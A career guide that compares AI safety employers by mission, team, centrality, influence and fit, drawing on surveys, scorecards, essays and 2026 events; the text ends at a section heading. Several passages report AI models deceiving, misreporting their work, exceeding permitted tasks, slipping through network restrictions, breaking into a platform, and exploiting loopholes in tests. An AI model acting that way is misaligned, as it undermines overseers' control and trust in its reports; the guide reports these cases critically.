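# How to choose among AI safety employers: mission, team, position in the field, influence and personal fit

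## The employers, the five criteria and the order of the search

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including harm from misuse, accidents and systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Until a few years ago, most people paid to do this work were in a few small nonprofits, university groups and company teams. The employers now include the companies that build the most powerful AI models, government bodies that test those models, and a growing number of nonprofits, think tanks and university labs. They disagree about strategy, and a candidate with two offers may find that people at one employer think the other is adding to the danger.

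An employer's business and an employee's job can have conflicting aims. A safety role is a job meant mainly to reduce severe risks from AI, whatever the employer's main business. Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models, employ people in both.

### Who hires for safety roles

| Kind of employer | Examples | Where the money comes from | What it produces |
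|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | Anthropic, OpenAI | Investors and customers | General AI models, plus safety research and safety policies |
| Newer research company | Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Investors, including chip makers | Research towards new AI systems, few products so far |
| Independent evaluator | METR, Apollo Research | Donations and grants, in some cases fees | Tests for dangerous abilities, assessments of companies' models |
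| Research nonprofit | Redwood Research, FAR AI | Mostly philanthropic grants | Technical safety research |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute (AISI), US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Taxpayers | Model testing, research, advice to government |
| Think tank | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Mostly philanthropic grants | Policy research and proposals |
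| University | Groups at UC Berkeley and Cambridge | Public research funding, fees, gifts | Papers and trained researchers |

The rows overlap. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, groups METR and Apollo Research with Redwood. METR and Apollo have their own row here because independent evaluators judge particular companies' models and usually need those companies' cooperation to do it well.

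80,000 Hours last updated that review substantially in August 2024, and mentions the newer research companies only in a note, with Safe Superintelligence as its example. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count that investors put $23 billion into 29 such companies founded over two years, and that fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion and sells a platform for customising AI models. Safe Superintelligence says it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, so despite its name, a good part of its work is presumably capabilities work in the sense defined above.

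Safety research inside a frontier company can look much like safety research elsewhere. Anthropic describes a project in which researchers in its fellows programme trained one model on number sequences generated by another model that had a preference for owls. The trained model picked up the preference from the numbers alone. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, even after rigorous filtering, provided both models shared the same base model. A nonprofit could run this experiment. According to 80,000 Hours, a frontier company offers stronger models, more computing power and more inside information. People have long disputed whether those advantages justify working there.

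These employers draw on overlapping pools of people. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the first cohort of Astra, a research fellowship, now work full-time in AI safety, at employers that include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood, METR, CAISI and AISI. MATS, one of the largest research fellowships, pairs newcomers with established researchers, and its *Summer 2026* lists groups at Anthropic, AISI and Redwood among the hosts. Someone who starts at an employer in one row of the table can often move to an employer in another, though 80,000 Hours cautions that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate over candidates who still hold a financial stake in a frontier company.

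### The five criteria

Mission covers what the organisation is trying to achieve and its theory of change, the steps by which its work should reduce risk. An evaluator, for example, might test a model, find a dangerous ability and tell the company or a government, leading to a delayed or altered release. Any of these steps can fail, and even if the test is sound, the company can release the model anyway.

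Team quality means the skill and honesty of the people a new hire would work with every day, their judgement about what is worth doing, and the time they give to teaching. Teaching matters most for beginners. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) calls alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) "mentorship-constrained" and advises inexperienced researchers to make finding a good mentor their first priority, even if that mentor works outside the field.

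Centrality is how closely an organisation is tied to the people and institutions whose decisions or research matter in the field. AISI, for example, claims on its own site to have played a central role in the discussions and commitments at two international AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

Influence is how much a particular role can change decisions, research directions or the use of resources. A junior post in a very central organisation may have almost none, while a research lead at a nonprofit of fifteen people may decide what half the staff work on next year.

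Personal fit is how well a person is likely to perform in a role, and how long they can sustain it, compared with other people and other roles. Ngo describes it as a combination of what someone is really good at and what they really enjoy. He says the difference between great and mediocre fit "swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of jobs in the field, but he offers this as his opinion and cites no data.

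Mission and centrality describe the organisation, so they are the same for everyone who joins. Influence describes the role, team quality describes the immediate colleagues, and personal fit describes the match between one person and one job. A ranking of organisations can therefore cover at most two of the five criteria. Jobs within the same company can differ greatly. For example, 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful AI systems against theft does good however responsible the company is, and that working in the same company's communications department does not.

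The split also affects when a candidate can judge each criterion. Outsiders can form a first impression of mission and centrality from published work, funding announcements and past conduct. They learn about team, influence and fit mostly through interviews and work trials, which are short periods of real work, usually paid, that let both sides assess each other.

### Counterfactual impact and career capital

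The value of a job well done is a poor guide to the value of taking it, because someone else might have done it. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. In the simplest case there is one job, one candidate and one runner-up, and each of the two has something else to do:

impact of accepting = (candidate in the job + runner-up elsewhere) − (runner-up in the job + candidate elsewhere)

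In an invented example, the candidate would do 10 units of good in the job and 5 elsewhere, while the runner-up would do 8 in the job and 4 elsewhere. If the candidate accepts, the total is 14 units (10 plus 4). If the candidate declines, it is 13 (5 plus 8). Accepting therefore adds only 1 unit, although the job appears to be worth 10.

Nobody has these numbers in real life, and the runner-up displaces someone else in turn. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work, is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It is especially skeptical of the argument that taking a harmful job does no harm because another applicant would have taken it. An offer is some evidence that the employer expects the candidate to do the work better than the next person, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

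The evidence about training programmes has the same problem. Thomas-Walters (2026) points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. She examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. In MATS's alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen may well have entered the field without help. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into the work sooner, which is a reasonable aim but a different claim from bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered. Constellation's 80% figure has the same weakness, because it shows where Astra's fellows went but not where they would have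 gone without Astra.

Career capital also complicates a simple comparison of jobs. It covers the skills, connections, reputation, savings and character that make later work more effective. 80,000 Hours thinks it can matter more than direct impact for people at the start of a career, since a junior role changes little and leaves decades to use what the person learned. Character is included on the view that jobs and colleagues shape a person's beliefs. A candidate who thinks an employer is careless about risk may be less convinced of this after two years there, more for social reasons than for good ones. Career capital is best treated as a result of the five criteria rather than a sixth, because good colleagues help a person build skill, and working at a central organisation builds connections and reputation.

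### Who gives the advice

Most of the advice on this choice comes from three kinds of source. The first is 80,000 Hours' review, which draws on three surveys of people it regards as experts. The second is a guide Ngo wrote in 2023, while he worked at OpenAI. The third is largely forum posts and personal essays by people who faced the choice themselves.

The essays are the most concrete. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains Carlsmith's move from one of the field's main funders to a frontier company. Geoffrey Irving wrote *Reflections on AISI* as he prepared to leave the institute after two years. He calls the job his favourite to date and says he is leaving for family reasons and will start a nonprofit. *How I made my career choices* describes a researcher's year and a half or so of testing fit in a doctoral programme, at MATS and at two research organisations, which the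 researcher found bumpy but very useful. Such essays generally come from people who had offers to choose from, and less often from people who applied for a year and gave up.

Many of the advisers also have ties to the employers or funders they discuss. 80,000 Hours recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky on how AI companies can reduce risks, and discloses in a note that he cofounded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). 80,000 Hours also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Carlsmith says he showed his essay to the communications staff of his old and new employers before publishing it, and that he speaks only for himself.

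These ties do not all bias the advice in the same direction. Coefficient Giving has also funded several of the nonprofits and think tanks that 80,000 Hours suggests as alternatives to a frontier company. The review is also cautious about frontier companies. Its verdict on them is "it's complicated", and it advises against most jobs there unless readers trust the leadership. Because the field is small, an adviser who knows the employers well has usually worked for one, taken money from one or has family ties to one by marriage. A candidate gains more from consulting a second adviser with different ties than from searching at length for one with none.

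### How selective the field is

Most public figures on selectivity cover fellowships, the fixed-term research and training programmes through which many people enter the field, and are of little use for judging permanent jobs. In spring 2026, one author estimated that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She based this on her own research, which was then unpublished, so readers could not see which programmes she had counted or whether she had included unfinished applications.

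Counts published by two programmes give higher acceptance rates than the estimate. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) records 126 offers from 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 programme, or 5.7%. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, or 5.8%. Pivotal (2026), which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, puts its own rate lower, at around 3%, and that of similar programmes at 1 to 5%. Its earlier post, *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, puts the rate at 3.5%. The estimate is therefore believable for some programmes but too low for at least two. Until someone publishes a proper list of rates, 3 to 6% is a safer range to plan with.

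Even when an offer rate comes from actual counts, an applicant's own chance may differ from it. At MATS, 804 applicants reached the stage at which individual research groups review candidates, and about 16% of them got an offer. Applicants could choose several tracks. About 6% of those who chose the main experimental track got an offer, compared with 2% of those who chose computing infrastructure. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) notes that about 26% of applicants had applied in an earlier round, so someone who keeps applying over several years has a better chance than the rate for one round suggests.

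A rejection carries little information. MATS (2026) compared its data on applicants with mentors' later ratings and concluded that the application explains at most about a quarter of the variation in ratings, although the figure for single cohorts ranged from 8% to 34%. A timed coding test predicted admission but was unrelated to mentors' later ratings. Because mentors rated only admitted applicants, such links look weaker than they would among all applicants, but the selection is still noisy. The letters seldom help. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post based on rejection letters from some 20 organisations, criticises many of them for sending the same text to applicants who just missed and those who never had a chance.

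Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on one unsuccessful MATS application: 4 on the general form, 13 on the sections for particular research groups, 2 on the coding test and 3 on a work test. If every applicant spent that long and 5.7% succeeded, applicants would collectively spend about 385 hours per offer. The true figure is lower because most people drop out before the work test, and yeedrag found that much of the text could be reused directly in other applications. Pivotal has shortened its main form to take under an hour. Entering the field can be difficult even for experienced professionals. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' work experience, who described it as the most complicated career change they had made.

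### Applying first, researching afterwards

Given these odds, a candidate who studies every employer before applying will spend most of that effort on employers who reject them. *Which AI Safety Org to Join?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests applying to many organisations first, then researching only those that show interest. The post is for engineers who would otherwise apply everywhere and research nothing, because they think the alternative is two years of study. It assumes that organisations differ widely in how much good they do and that some may do harm.

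Candidates save time by researching only the employers that reply with interest. If a careful look at one employer takes five hours, twenty employers take a hundred. If five of the twenty reply, the total falls to twenty-five hours. This order also suits the criteria, because three of them are hard to judge before the candidate has met anyone.

As a quick way to research an organisation, the post suggests finding recent posts about it on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers use, and checking the most upvoted comments for polite warnings that its work is unsafe. Commenters disliked this. One objected that almost every organisation has groups that think it useless, great or harmful, so finding one of these groups does little to show which is right. Another would rather ask people who work in the field and the wider machine-learning community. The author partly conceded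 and added advice to read the posts themselves. The method is still a quick way to collect arguments about an employer, but the candidate has to judge them.

Even people who apply widely need to do some research first. More than half of yeedrag's 22 hours went on sections for particular research groups, which take some research to write well, and Pivotal says that a strong match with a specific mentor can often matter more than overall background. Mass applications also miss jobs that nobody has advertised. Ngo describes a friend who held jobs at four leading alignment organisations. None of the jobs existed until she wrote to suggest that the organisations hire someone like her.

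The more serious problem is that an offer affects the candidate's judgement. By then the candidate has a salary in view, a deadline, and weeks of effort that a refusal would seem to waste. Most of the people they can ask work for the employer. The post warns that whoever talks to candidates has the job of convincing them to join, and 80,000 Hours adds that a company's staff tend to believe in its decisions, so even their honest answers give a biased picture. The offer may also be for a different job, as 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for risk-reducing ones. None of these sources measures how much an offer biases a candidate's judgement, but it probably makes them more inclined to accept.

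The post leaves readers to define "interested", and their definition determines how much this bias affects them. At MATS in summer 2026, 24% of applicants reached a work test or an interview, and 5.7% got an offer. At those rates, a candidate who starts researching employers when invited to that stage would look into about four times as many as one who waits for offers, but still only a quarter of the full list. They would also do the research before they had an offer to turn down, and with time to ask interviewers awkward questions. Half an hour on each employer's mission before applying is enough to rule out those the candidate would refuse at any salary, and to write down, while they have no offer to lose, what discovery would make them refuse the others.

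## Mission: checking what an organisation does against what it says

Most AI safety employers have much the same mission statement. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit scorecard of AI companies published twice a year, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Hardly any competitor would claim a lesser goal. A candidate learns more by writing out the organisation's theory of change as a chain of steps, finding the step most likely to fail, and then looking for evidence that the organisation follows the theory even when that requires sacrifices. A rough version takes half an hour before applying, and a serious offer justifies spending a day on it.

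### The chain for an independent evaluator

An evaluator's work reduces risk if:

1. a developer gives it good enough access to the model, early enough;
2. its test finds a dangerous ability, if the model has one;
3. its report reaches someone with the power to act;
4. that person, at the developer or at a regulator, delays, restricts or changes the release.

The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. With invented figures of 90%, 80%, 70% and 20%, the product is about 10%. Raising the first figure to 100% increases the product only to about 11%, while raising the last to 40% doubles it. The steps also affect each other, since a developer that expects a report to delay its release has a reason to offer less access.

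The companies' survey answers give some idea of the real figures. OpenAI lets evaluators test versions without the usual safety training and shows them the model's written reasoning if they need it. But when asked about the longest continuous access before release, the companies that answered chose "more than two weeks", although the options went up to more than five weeks. OpenAI also said that outside tests of its model finished only after many of its own staff had begun using it, which is too late if the danger comes from running the model inside the company. Google DeepMind acknowledged that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and left them out of the model's summary documentation. The Institute found that no company had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm.

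What evaluators can report depends heavily on the developer's consent. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish what they find before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own safety documentation. METR published its own report under these terms and noted that OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes high-level summaries and keeps the final say over them. According to OpenAI, some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private.

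The last step looks weakest. OpenAI said in the survey that it has no written policy of notifying any authority when a model exceeds the risk level at which its own rules forbid release. US regulators can't be relied on yet either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models, but all three were still proposals in December 2026. The government can sometimes stop a release without them. The US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its public launch in June. The Institute cites national security as the reason and does not connect the order to any outside evaluator's report.

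Someone considering a job at an evaluator should therefore ask when one of its reports last changed a release, and what the developer would have done otherwise. They should also look for times when the evaluator put its future access at risk, such as by publishing an unwelcome result, turning down restrictive publication terms, or saying openly that two weeks was too short. The Institute's reviewers think that payment from developers limits an evaluator's independence, while one developer told the survey that its payments do not depend on the evaluator's conclusions. This question will become more pressing because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That may strengthen the fourth step, but it also gives evaluators more clients they could lose.

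### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that an organisation would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it says, because the action requires a sacrifice. The action must be worth the sacrifice to a sincere organisation but not to an insincere one. The idea comes from economics, particularly Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on how job applicants use education to prove their ability.

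Suppose an action costs a company C. Being believed is worth B to it, through easier recruitment, say, or friendlier regulators. If the company really cares about safety, the action is worth a further V. An insincere company acts only if B is greater than C, and a sincere one acts if B + V is greater than C. The action therefore separates the two only when

B < C < B + V

A company usually gains more in goodwill from publishing a safety framework than it gives up, so publication is very weak evidence that it cares about safety. Refusing a sacrifice that would bankrupt it is also weak evidence, because a company that cares about safety may still refuse. The informative actions are sacrifices that outweigh the goodwill they earn but that the company could survive, and outsiders can check several kinds.

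| Signal | Where to look | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money, computing power and staff for safety | Survey replies, team pages, interviews | The company decides what counts as safety |
| Delayed or cancelled releases | News reports, launch announcements | The product may have been unfit to sell anyway |
| Governance with real powers | Safety frameworks, company charters | Executives may be able to overrule the body concerned |
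| Freedom to publish | Staff papers that make the employer's models look bad | Outsiders never see the papers it blocked |
| Promises kept after they became inconvenient | Older versions of policies | Some promises never come due |

Governance is the easiest of these to check on paper, and the results are poor. The Institute's reviewers note that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safety decisions. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives, and they found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. Anthropic, which did best, has a named officer responsible for its policy and gets outside reviews of its risk reports. But outsiders can't tell whether such powers are real until somebody uses them against the company's commercial interest.

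### Two promises that came due

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. Because OpenAI's computing power was growing, this was a smaller promise than it sounded. If the total had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have come to about 0.25% of it by 2027. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the 2024 post in which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched a scorecard of AI companies, made the same point: on public information, the least OpenAI could do and still keep its word was "quite little". In OpenAI's favour, one participant in the thread had heard OpenAI employees outside the team complain that the team had too much computing power, and had found that people on the team treated their share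 as a real strategic asset.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that it never received the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the work across its research groups. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI's 2026 survey reply lists teams working on interpretability, oversight, automating alignment research and other safety topics, so the work continued in some form. The reply gives no figure for these teams' computing power.

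The promise was a poor signal even before the team ended, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company was keeping it. A better promise states a clear total and a date, and someone is able to check it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, came closer in March 2026, when it committed to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months. Outsiders can check the total in March 2027, but they may struggle to tell how much of it went to safety, because the wider programme also covers health.

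Anthropic's promise was more specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and 80,000 Hours credits it with apparently prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents. The policy included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not ready. Such a pledge is easy to keep while models are weak but becomes much harder to keep as they grow stronger. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, telling TIME that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on.

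Kaplan may well be right. If a pause by one company only lets less careful ones take the lead, a sincere company could refuse to pause. A policy that describes what Anthropic will do is also more useful to the public than one it would break in a crisis. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, when it made the pledge. One of the Institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A candidate should assume that Anthropic might rewrite its remaining commitments if they become hard enough to keep.

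This does little to distinguish Anthropic from its rivals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlights the Institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. A company can sincerely hold that position, but it doesn't have to give anything up until the others agree.

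Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract to keep a promise. It refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic takes those two limits seriously, though it is less certain that it can enforce them. Reporters later pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a military strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

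There has been less time to see whether more recent promises are kept. In September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work within the company. OpenAI was allowing at least some form of them by December, according to *AI #197* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The value of the promise will depend on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish it.

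### A cancelled release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points and that safety always involves a trade-off.

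The decision meant giving up a product OpenAI could have sold. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had become more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. OpenAI made the decision just before its annual developer conference, where it usually shows off new products. It had also recently paused training and some other uses of its most capable models, after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions.

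Two facts weaken the signal. First, a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have held it back. Second, the delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and that it had resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. Customers waited about two to seven weeks beyond the planned October launch.

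An outside test of the successor is mildly encouraging. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives GPT-6.2 Astra the lowest rate, 0.8% over 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Exploiting loopholes is a different fault from the ones that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, so the result does not prove that OpenAI fixed those. On balance, the episode is decent evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a launch when that means a delay of several weeks, but weak evidence about what would happen if it meant a year's delay or losing the lead over Anthropic.

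### Counting safety staff

Companies rarely publish how many people work on safety, though headcount should be a simple measure of their commitment, since salaries are expensive and people are easy to count. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It answered "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions.

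The other companies replied with lists of teams. Anthropic described its origin as a safety research lab and named groups working on alignment, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects. Companies have a fair reason to be cautious about giving a single number, because someone who trains a model to follow instructions is both doing safety work and improving the product. But a company that wanted outsiders to know could publish a count and explain who it includes.

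A candidate can learn more in an interview by asking how many people work mainly on severe risks, what share of the technical staff they make up, and how both figures have changed over the past year. The share matters because a team can grow more slowly than the rest of the company.

### What the scorecards measure

The AI Safety Index is the broadest public comparison. Its latest edition, Summer 2026, grades nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The Institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. The three domains below bear most directly on mission.

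| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Existential safety here means preparing for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, so the order of the top three barely depends on which domain a reader cares about. Small differences deserve less trust, because the report gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C+ in one place and a C in its table.

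The grades depend heavily on disclosure. The Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, cannot verify what companies tell it, and may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document. The grades also reflect the Institute's own views. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A candidate who thinks such a ban is a mistake has reason to discount the second indicator. Because the evidence stops in early June, the grades don't reflect the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, or the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

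Other scorecards are narrower or out of date. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. Gray Swan's tracker tests models, so it can show how a product behaves but not who at the company can delay its release. Older career advice may still recommend AI Lab Watch, which is no longer maintained. Stein-Perlman announced this in September 2025, saying he might return or hand the site to someone else, and the Institute dates the last update to 15 September 2025. The site's list of things companies ought to do is still a useful source of interview questions, but its scores predate the 2026 policy changes.

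### Nonprofits and government bodies

Candidates tend to be easier on nonprofits because they have no shareholders, but funders can also influence what an organisation does. If one foundation provides most of its income, staff may avoid conclusions that would embarrass the foundation, or drift towards whatever it currently likes to fund, without being told to. A candidate can ask what share of the budget comes from the largest funder, how many months the organisation could survive without it, and when it last published something the funder disliked. Having no funders also has drawbacks. AI Lab Watch was one person's project, which *Introducing AI Lab Watch* described as "unincorporated, unfunded". Nobody could pressure him by threatening a grant, but the scorecard ended when he stopped working on it.

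A nonprofit can also produce good reports that change nothing. The Future of Life Institute publishes its Index on the theory that grades put pressure on companies, and that pressure improves their practices. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. Since then, Meta has improved its grade, three of the others have kept theirs and four have slipped. The Institute says that companies still rarely set numerical risk thresholds, a weakness it had identified in earlier editions. The Index may still be useful, since grades might have fallen further without it and some companies answer its long survey, but the record shows that the weak step in the theory is the one from grades to changed practice. Someone with an offer from any research nonprofit or think tank should ask it to name one decision,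 made outside the organisation, that its work changed.

For government bodies, the danger is that ministers change the mandate. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US government replaced its own AI Safety Institute with CAISI. Both changes shifted the emphasis towards national security. Much of the work on cyberattacks and biological weapons fits the new mandates well, but research on other harms fits less well. A candidate should find out whether the job's subject is written into law or depends on the current minister, and what happened to projects and staff at the last change of direction. Private reporting makes the results of government bodies harder to judge than those of other employers. A government body may have persuaded a developer to fix a serious fault but be unable to disclose it, so a lack of published results is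 weaker evidence against it.

### Why staff and leavers both mislead

The obvious way to check any of this is to ask employees, who know far more than outsiders but who also chose to join and have chosen to stay. Pay also affects who stays. 80,000 Hours describes "golden handcuffs" at frontier companies, where high salaries and rewards for staying keep some people in their jobs longer than they think right.

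Former staff can be biased in the opposite direction. A company might have 100 safety staff, half of whom trust its leaders. If 10 of the trusting group and 30 of the doubters leave over two years, two-thirds of the remaining staff will trust the leaders, while three-quarters of the leavers will not. A candidate who talks only to current staff will then get the opposite impression from one who talks only to leavers, even though the workforce began evenly split. Those who speak in public are only some of the leavers, and exit agreements have sometimes kept critics quiet, as OpenAI's did until May 2024.

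Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a set of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself and in the organisation. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. The letter shows a candidate that a senior safety researcher felt this difficulty strongly enough to mention it when he left, but not what it involved, because Sharma named no decision that Anthropic got wrong. Nothing in the letter connects his resignation to Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy about two weeks later.

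Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week and explained why in the New York Times. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just begun to test. She argued that people had confided in the chatbot to an unusual degree, and that advertising would create an incentive to exploit what they had told it. OpenAI has said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig's account is more useful to a candidate than Sharma's because she named a decision that anyone can confirm and made a prediction that people can check later. However, it mainly concerns how OpenAI treats its users and offers little evidence about how the company handles catastrophic risk.

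Leaving can itself be a costly signal. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone, pledged to donate his equity. The pledge became news in the week Anthropic's shares began trading. Giving up that money is good evidence that Coxon means what he says, but no evidence that he is right. The same is true of a colleague who turns down a higher salary elsewhere to stay at Anthropic.

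Candidates can reduce the problem by asking both groups about events instead of opinions. For example, they can ask, "When did a safety concern last delay something, who raised it, and what happened to that person?" A second person can confirm the answer, whereas asking "Do you trust the leadership?" mostly reveals which group someone belongs to. It is especially useful to find people who left for reasons unrelated to the employer, such as a family move or the end of a fixed contract, and people who turned down an offer after a long look at how the organisation works internally.

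## Whether to work at a company that builds frontier AI

A candidate with an offer from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a similar company should first decide whether the job would do more harm than good, and compare it with other offers only if it wouldn't. Skilled colleagues, a senior title and a good personal fit all make someone more effective, so in a harmful job they increase the harm. People often compare offers by scoring each one on several points and adding up the scores, but this fails for a harmful job because it lets an excellent team make up for a doubtful mission.

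### Three questions

The candidate has to ask whether the company makes the world more dangerous, whether this job does, and whether they could do more good elsewhere. Someone can do good at a harmful company, but even a job that does good can do less good than one elsewhere.

A simple formula keeps the questions apart. Let C be the company's total effect on the world, and a the fraction by which one more employee strengthens everything the company does. Let s be the effect of the employee's own work on risk, after subtracting any harm that work causes, and o the good the person would do in the best job outside. Joining is the better choice if

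a × C + s > o

Suppose a frontier AI company does 20,000 units of net harm, and each employee strengthens it by one part in 10,000. Each employee then does 2 units of harm by helping the company. A salesperson who does no safety work does 2 units of harm overall. A safety researcher whose own work is worth 5 units does 3 units of good overall, but should still decline the job if they could do 4 units of good at a nonprofit.

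These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The formula also leaves out the view that some work is wrong whatever its consequences, and replaceability, which depends on the role's influence. It is mainly useful for identifying what two people disagree about. They may not have noticed, for example, that one thinks C is positive while the other thinks s is close to zero.

### The company as a whole

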